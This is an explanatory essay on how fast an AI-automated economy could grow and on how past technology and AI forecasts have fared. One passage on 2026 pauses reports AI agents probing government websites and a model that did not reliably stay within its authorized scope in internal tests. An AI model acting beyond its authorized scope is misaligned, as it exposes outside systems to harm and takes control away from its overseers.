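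Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate the energy used to make their silicon panels, so an economy that ran on them alone couldn't double in less than about eight months. Much of that energy goes into materials that protect the panels outdoors for 25 years. Binder has sketched a minimal system designed to last one year, in which steel staples hold down thin plastic films unrolled onto the ground. The films contain two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing material. Batteries made largely from iron ore store energy for the night.

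Power lines account for much of the energy needed to build this system. With overnight storage, Binder calculates an energy payback time of about 4 days if users are next to the panels, 10 days if they are 1,000 km away and 28 days if they are 3,000 km away. The corresponding minimum doubling times are 3, 7 and 20 days. Including the energy used to build the factories and the time construction takes raises the minimum for the 1,000 km version from 7 days to 16.

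Nobody has built such a system. Manufacturers don't yet make this type of perovskite panel at scale, and a catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, when it would need to last a year. The calculation shows only that energy doesn't rule out doubling times of a few weeks, not that robots, chips and machine tools could multiply that fast. Binder's model covers today's production methods, minus everything that serves only human workers. In that model, making energy free shortens the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because other industries, such as steel and machine tools, then limit growth.

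### If the growth rate keeps rising

Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to double in number between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. They base this range on how costs have fallen in other industries as production grew. If the first doubling takes a year and robots have to double n times before each doubling of the growth rate, the total time is

n + n/2 + n/4 + … = 2n years

Mathematically, the number of robots therefore becomes infinite after two years if n is 1, and after ten years if n is 5. The next table also shows when robots would be doubling every six and a half weeks. Rat populations can double in about six weeks in good conditions, and Davidson and Hadshar use this as a conservative guide to how fast complex machines might reproduce.

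| Doublings of robots before the growth rate doubles | Time until robots double every 6.5 weeks | Growth in robots by then | Mathematical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 years | 8-fold | 2 years |
| 3 | 5.25 years | 512-fold | 6 years |
| 5 | 8.75 years | 33,000-fold | 10 years |

All these times are proportional to the length of the first doubling. If that doubling takes three years, as the note's appendix might suggest, the limits move to 6 and 30 years. This range is much too wide to forecast the state of the physical economy ten years after robots start to build robots.

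Physical limits would constrain growth long before the number of robots became infinite. If silicon solar panels supplied all the energy and still took a year to generate as much as was used to make them, growth would stall even before the doubling time first fell from 12 months to 6. The pattern in the table can continue only if energy systems, mines and factories all improve as quickly as the robots do, because slow progress in any one of them would hold back the rest.

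Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how many robots the Earth could support. If humanoid robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches it and each ran on 100 watts, about as much as a human body uses, there could be about 100 trillion of them. Binder assumes that a robot draws about 1 kilowatt, which would lower the number to 10 trillion. Starting from 100,000 robots, those limits are about 30 and 27 doublings away, so even a tenfold error in the limit changes the timing very little if growth is exponential.

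### Robots in 2026

The existing robot population is growing much more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, up 9% in a year. At that rate, the number doubles in about eight years. Davidson and Hadshar say the most recent doubling took six years, so growth shows no sign yet of accelerating.

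Factories installed about 603,000 new robots in 2025, according to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*, but the number in operation rose by only about 420,000, so roughly three in ten new robots replaced old ones. China installed 59% of the new robots. ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026) reports that the International Federation of Robotics expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which implies growth of about 7% a year.

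Most of these machines are fixed arms that repeat programmed movements, so their sales are a poor guide to how fast more flexible robots might spread. Sales of professional service robots, which mostly work outside manufacturing, are growing faster. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) reports that shipments rose by 24% in 2025, to almost 250,000, of which 117,000 were transport and logistics robots.

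Humanoid robots are still rare. About 7,000 were sold worldwide for industrial and professional use in 2025, many of them to collect training data rather than do useful work. Carmakers testing them usually have fewer than ten each. DCNews also reports a Bank of America forecast of 90,000 shipments in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. Shipments would then double roughly every year from 2026, about as fast as Davidson and Hadshar's first robot doubling. But people would still be building most of these robots, so this growth would be evidence of strong demand and investment rather than of robots sustaining their own growth by building more robots.

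Robot prices vary with size and ability. Binder puts Unitree's child-sized G1 at about $13,500 and reports that Tesla is aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. If a $30,000 robot could replace a worker who costs $30 an hour and run around the clock, it would pay for itself in about six weeks. The payback time depends heavily on performance. A $100,000 robot that works 4,000 hours a year at half a person's speed would take 20 months, even with no repairs or supervision.

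### Parts, minerals and fuel

Even if robots were cheap, a shortage of the machines that make their parts would limit how fast they could multiply. Binder notes that machine tools, which cut and shape metal, are already in short supply. In an industrial boom, investors would at first bid up the prices of these tools and the wages of construction workers, so physical goods could become more expensive before they became cheaper.

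Chips are a less certain limit. In the discussion below *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argues that chips could become the bottleneck, though perhaps only after several doublings, because making the most advanced ones is complex and production takes a long time to expand. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the capital the economy would need, so the economy could build extra capacity to make up for long lead times, but he concedes that one of his broad industry categories could hide a bottleneck. A low cost share is weak evidence against a bottleneck, because a robot can't work without a controller, however little the controller costs.

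Minerals look less restrictive, though copper could become much harder to mine. Most of the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and equipment would take about another 800 million tonnes, as much as people have mined so far. The average copper content of ore has already fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%. Binder estimates that mining copper for an economy ten times as large would take about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne, though he says his method is probably unreliable at that scale. Manufacturers could use aluminium instead in much of the wiring. Aluminium is far more abundant, and an aluminium cable is thicker than a copper cable that carries the same current but weighs half as much.

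The same tables show that oil and gas limit growth more than metals do. If mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc took ten times as much equipment, the maximum growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77 a year. The same increase for oil and gas would cut it to 0.41. Binder calculates that building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil, so a rapidly growing economy would probably have to switch to other energy sources. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage at projected 2030 costs, the growth rate is 0.45, a doubling time of about 18 months. A reader objected that four hours of storage isn't nearly enough, and Binder agreed, so growth on solar power would probably be slower than this.

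### What could slow the loop or stop it

The loop depends on robots gaining skills they lack today, including handling unfamiliar objects reliably. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate machinery, because some of those jobs already require spatial reasoning and fast control. He points out that people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, which shows that the hardware can do skilled work when controlled well. This is a strong argument that robot bodies aren't the main obstacle, but a weaker guide to when robots will gain these skills, since AI could learn most office work years before it learned the remaining remote jobs.

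Any tasks that robots still couldn't do would be weak links of the kind that Jones and Tonetti describe, and could hold back growth. Binder replies that displaced workers could move into those tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, and everyone could do it, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. If production doubled every year, that would take about four years. But if only a tenth of the displaced workers could learn that task, the share of the workforce doing it would rise from 5% to 14.5%, and production could grow only 2.9-fold.

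Governments could also forbid or restrict automated factories. Binder expects such limits to fail eventually, because any country that allowed the factories would become far richer and better armed than its rivals. That argument works better for large industrial countries than for small ones. If the only country that allowed them had 1% of the world's industry, and its output doubled every 1.2 years, it would take about eight years to match the world's current industry. It would also need machine tools and chips, which other governments could refuse to sell. Regulation could therefore delay automated factories for a long time, even if a permanent ban was impossible.

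Land limits the economy's eventual size more than its growth rate, but a fast-growing economy would soon reach that limit. By Binder's figures, his solar films could supply all the energy the world uses today from about 0.3% of its land. If energy use doubled a little more than eight times, the films would cover all the land. That would take about eight years if energy use doubled every year, and less than five months if it doubled every 16 days. People would presumably object to losing the land long before then, as they already object to data centres.

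A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asks who would buy the output if the economy doubled every month, since people don't need a new car every other day. Others reply that factories could keep buying from one another, or that governments could use the output in an arms race. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output could therefore double a little over three times before this source of demand ran out. Growth beyond that would depend on what the owners of the machines wanted to build.

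Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is an interview with Binder. The forum user who reposted it thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. This is a fair description of the input-output estimate, which gives the fastest growth that existing production methods allow. A forecast would also need the probabilities of full automation, high investment and governments allowing the factories, and the input-output tables contain no information about any of these.

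## How well past extrapolations did and how errors compound

Many older technology forecasts have reached their target dates, although forecasts about self-multiplying robots can't be tested yet. Researchers have cost records for dozens of technologies, some covering several decades. Enough AI forecasts made since 2022 have also come due for people to score them.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

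Moore's law began as a rule about the number of transistors on a chip, but researchers also use the name for a general claim that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed a different rule, based on aircraft. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative production, the number of units ever made, doubles:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−w)

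Here a is the cost of the first unit and w sets how quickly cost falls. If w is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by about 20%.

Moore's law makes progress depend on time alone, while Wright's law makes it depend on how much has been produced. The two are hard to tell apart because the production of most technologies has grown exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall by about 7% a year under either law. If cumulative production then started to double every 18 months, costs would fall by about 14% a year under Wright's law but still by 7% under Moore's.

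AI forecasters face the same choice. METR's doubling times treat the time horizon as a function of date alone, as in Moore's law, while Whitfill and colleagues' slowdown model makes it depend on compute, which is closer to Wright's law. As long as compute grows steadily, forecasters can't tell from the historical record which is right. The choice matters most when compute growth changes, because the two forecasts then diverge.

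### How errors grow with time

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared several such laws on 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer. It used *hindcasting*, which means fitting a law to the data up to some past year and checking its forecasts for later years. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much from one technology to another as from one law to another. Combining the two laws wouldn't help much, since *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that they usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

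Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. In their basic model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The expected squared error of a forecast is then

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

- K is the typical size of a yearly shock.
- m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend.
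- τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks.

The first τ comes from the accumulating shocks. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend, and it becomes the larger term when the forecast covers a longer period than the data. The next table applies the formula with K = 0.15, the value for solar modules. An entry of 2 means the actual cost is typically about twice or half the forecast.

| Yearly changes in the data | 1 year ahead | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
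|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 hindcasts of up to 20 years, and the squared errors were about twice what the basic formula gives. When they let part of each year's shock carry over into the next, the expected errors matched the actual ones well.

In 2013 dollars, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. Extrapolating from the last 33 yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond forecast that module prices would probably keep falling by about 10% a year, with about a 5% chance of being no lower in 2030 than in 2013. Nuclear power arrived at around the same time as solar, but its electricity became two or three times as expensive. For several decades, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. These cases show that experts can miss a trend and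 that two promising new technologies can have very different trends.

The hindcasts probably overstate how well extrapolation works. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity. They judged this from the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had.

They also found that fast-improving technologies are less predictable. On average, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. If algorithmic efficiency for AI rises 2.5-fold a year and follows the same pattern, K is about 0.7. A typical shock could then turn one year's 2.5-fold gain into anything from 1.2-fold to fivefold. This is a rough guide, because AI improves slightly faster than anything in their sample, but it suggests that AI forecasts need wider error bars than solar panel forecasts, even when the AI trend looks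 smooth.

Success with single technologies also doesn't carry over easily to whole economies. *Technological knowledge progress* applied the same laws to 66 developing and emerging economies between 1995 and 2017 and got mixed results. Some of the laws implied that technological knowledge would double in about five years, while Wright's law implied that slow learning would delay the doubling by 18 years.

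### Forecasts of benchmarks and time horizons

A 2022 tournament collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to come due. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The largest surprise was that an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance.

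Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the rule either.

A later group that was more enthusiastic about AI made more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The table shows their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

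| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
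| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI's o3 had already raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey. Still, the group's forecasts were about right for most of the benchmarks. Members who expected human-level machines soonest were no more accurate than the rest.

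Forecasts made since then have mostly underestimated the speed of progress. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its panel for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3.1 hours.

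The writer Benjamin Todd scored his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he forecast a FrontierMath score of only 32% for the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and was 94% by September 2026.

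Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the older, slower one. He also hadn't appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. This follows from the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use for the ECI, where equal steps in ability multiply the odds of success by equal amounts. Both steps roughly double the odds, whereas going from 10% to 12%, also two points, raises them by less than a quarter. Someone who counts percentage points will therefore underestimate how much a model with a very low score is likely to improve.

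The main exceptions to this pattern were the leaders of AI companies, who Todd says were only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months. Even the longest of these delays is a small error in the date, but progress that takes 18 months instead of six is only a third as fast as promised.

Forecasters haven't always underestimated the speed of AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey in which 352 AI researchers had predicted the dates of 32 milestones about six years earlier, and judged the researchers' overall view of progress "just right".

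The most striking miss was in mathematics, on a question with no trend line to extend. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median expert forecast of 60% that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September 2026, although mathematicians may need years to confirm it. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. If the proof holds, he was wrong about how capability turns into discoveries, in a field where discoveries need no laboratory.

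### Scenarios

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is harder to score because it tells a connected story. AI automates coding early in 2027, and progress then accelerates to superintelligence within the year. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and concludes that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of the story takes about 18 months.

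The grade depends on how the group combines its 15 predictions. Averaging them individually gives 75%, but seven of them concern compute, so the group preferred to average by category. Some of the slippage came from the group's revised estimate of the starting point. It had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, so its new estimate for the end of that year was close to its old one for the beginning. The group had also drawn a published curve incorrectly. METR's 80% time horizon grew at only 66% of that curve's pace, but it was on pace with the group's central model.

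Todd reports a later estimate of 70–90%, which would make *AI 2027* one of the more accurate forecasts. However, these grades cover only the period before the scenario's feedback loop begins. A forecast could be accurate about 2025 and still be wrong about whether AI research then accelerates.

Another well-known scenario essay, *Situational Awareness*, predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds that three of the essay's eight major predictions are on track and one, that freely available models would fade, is clearly wrong. The other four were still open or too early to grade. Year-ahead predictions are easier to check. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

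### Revenue, use and physical technologies

People who forecast the benchmarks well still underestimated revenue by almost half. The 421 respondents often expected revenue to grow two- or threefold in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. Forecasts for 2026 were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of the year, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* predicted only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

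AI use at work also grew faster than forecasters expected. Most thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. However, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Revenue and use can therefore exceed forecasts for years without showing how much more the economy produces.

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament who underestimated progress in AI overestimated progress in physical technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Two technologies are too few for a general rule, and neither depends much on AI, but these errors are a reason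 not to raise every forecast of technological progress just because forecasts of AI have been too low.

### Why a good record may not carry over

Extrapolation assumes that whatever produced the past trend will keep working the same way. It often does for a while, and then the rate changes. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of launching payloads into space closely follows Wright's law, but that costs began to fall faster with experience around 2010. Its central forecast, a fall from about $3,800 per kilogram today to $300 in 2040, assumes that payloads keep growing at their average rate since 2010. Someone who extrapolated from the whole record in 2010 would have underestimated how fast costs would fall. Extrapolating only from the years since then will lead to the opposite error if the recent pace doesn't last.

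The forecast errors Farmer and Lafond measured include the effects of such breaks, since they come from the real histories of technologies like solar panels, plastics and memory chips. But those technologies could not do the research that improved them. If AI does take over AI research, its growth rate could keep rising, and a record of ordinary breaks would be a poor guide to the size of the error.

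Early data are a weak test of whether this has begun. If one quantity doubles every six months, and another takes six and a half months to double the first time and 5% less time for each later doubling, the two never differ by more than about 8% during the first two years. After five years, the second is four times as large as the first. After eight years it is more than a thousand times as large, and it reaches infinity in under eleven years. An 8% difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's time horizons, and Epoch AI's test for acceleration also couldn't distinguish between several accelerating curves.

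An extrapolation toward infinity can also start from a poor example. Henry Adams based his law of acceleration on coal, but Farmer and Lafond note that coal's inflation-adjusted price was about the same in the early 2010s as in 1890.

Forecasters' track records don't show whose long-run forecasts to trust, either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on questions that had already been settled and beliefs about risks up to 2100. That result concerns catastrophes rather than the pace of technology, but forecasting either one involves a similar difficulty. The settled questions mostly tested whether existing trends would continue, while the disputed ones depend on whether something new will interrupt them.

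### When uncertain numbers multiply

A forecast of technological progress from AI trends multiplies several numbers, and the errors in those numbers multiply too. Suppose that a forecaster multiplies three elasticities, each of which could easily be twice or half the best estimate. More exactly, a factor of 2 is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, and the three errors are independent. The errors then combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

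uncertainty of the product = 2^√3 ≈ 3.3

If the best estimate is that technology will grow by 2% a year, the one-standard-deviation range is about 0.6% to 6.6%. At any steady rate in that range, technology would be between 1.2 and 6.9 times as advanced as today after 30 years.

Feedback makes the same uncertainty matter more. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate for the software loop is 0.56, also a product of three factors. Growth fades if the true value is below 1 and accelerates on its own if it is above 1. With a factor-of-2 uncertainty in each factor, the range runs from 0.17 to 1.9, with a 31% chance that the true value is above 1, so both outcomes are plausible.

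Better measurement would narrow this uncertainty quickly. If each factor were uncertain by only 20%, the product would be uncertain by a factor of 1.4, and the chance of exceeding 1 would fall to about 3%. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If all three factors were wrong in the same direction by a factor of 2, the product would be wrong by a factor of 8. The errors in this calibration probably partly offset one another, because a higher estimate of algorithmic progress requires a lower estimate of how much capability each efficiency gain adds.

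### When speed is partly a decision

People can also choose to slow down, though the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that they wouldn't. In Fisher and Severini's summary, he thought superintelligent machines would be so valuable that people would stop at nothing to build them first. If he was right, a forecaster could ignore what companies and governments say they want.

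Events in 2026 count against the strongest version of that claim. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, after a two-week pause in other training. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for public release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. But AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in an entry for 19 November, three to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra was due.

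Short pauses make little difference to a long forecast. If the time horizon doubles every 89 to 196 days, a two-week halt leaves it 5–10% shorter than it would have been, which is far less than the error in measuring it. A lasting reduction in the growth rate matters much more. If the doubling time rose from 131 days to 262, the horizon after two years would be about a seventh as long as it would otherwise have been.

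Whether a lasting slowdown will happen is a political question, so it can't be forecast from a trend line. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for companies and governments to coordinate on the pace of progress. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

Most published forecasts give a single number that already includes the chance of regulation or a pause. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in what year most panellists would agree that AI can outperform top professionals at almost all non-physical work, assuming that this happens before 2100. The median expert said 2050. Each expert's answer reflects whatever chance they gave to regulation or a pause, and the survey closed in May, before the pauses began. The AI Futures Project did adjust its timetable for slower growth in compute and staff,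 but not for a decision to stop. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would end in mid-2029, or in mid-2030 with the adjustment.

Separate forecasts for each political scenario would be more informative than an average. At METR's 131-day doubling time, the horizon would grow from 12 hours to a work-month in about 16 months, or 32 if politics halved the growth rate. Someone who gives the slower path a one-in-five chance could report the average, about 19 months, but neither path reaches a work-month then. Anyone who later changed their mind about the politics would also have to work out how much of the 19 months was due to politics.

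### Where current forecasters disagree

In the same survey, the median expert expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Starting from 1.5 hours at the survey's launch, the horizon would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027 even at METR's slowest doubling time. The experts' median for the end of 2026, 3.4 hours, also implies a doubling about every seven months. They then seem to expect a sharp slowdown, with little more than one further doubling in the next three or four years. This reading is rough, because the medians for the two questions may reflect different people's views, but most of the disagreement with the trend is about what happens after 2026.

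Some of the experts' widest disagreements are about AI's effects. The experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter about as much as electricity, and another 35% that it will matter at least as much as agriculture. Murphy and colleagues found that in the panel's earlier surveys, about half of the total variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Asking more experts would therefore give a more precise estimate of the average opinion without making any of them much more certain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found substantial disagreement even about benchmark scores.

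Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, differ mainly in degree. When they graded the scenario, Kokotajlo's median was that AI would automate coding in 2029 and reach superintelligence about a year later. Lifland expected automated coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence about two years after that.

Epoch AI describes a deeper disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. They disagree mainly about how well benchmark scores measure AI's progress toward doing people's work, which Erdil doubts more than Lifland does, rather than about how fast the scores will rise. Another year of accurate benchmark forecasts would do little to settle this, because both of them could have made the same forecasts.
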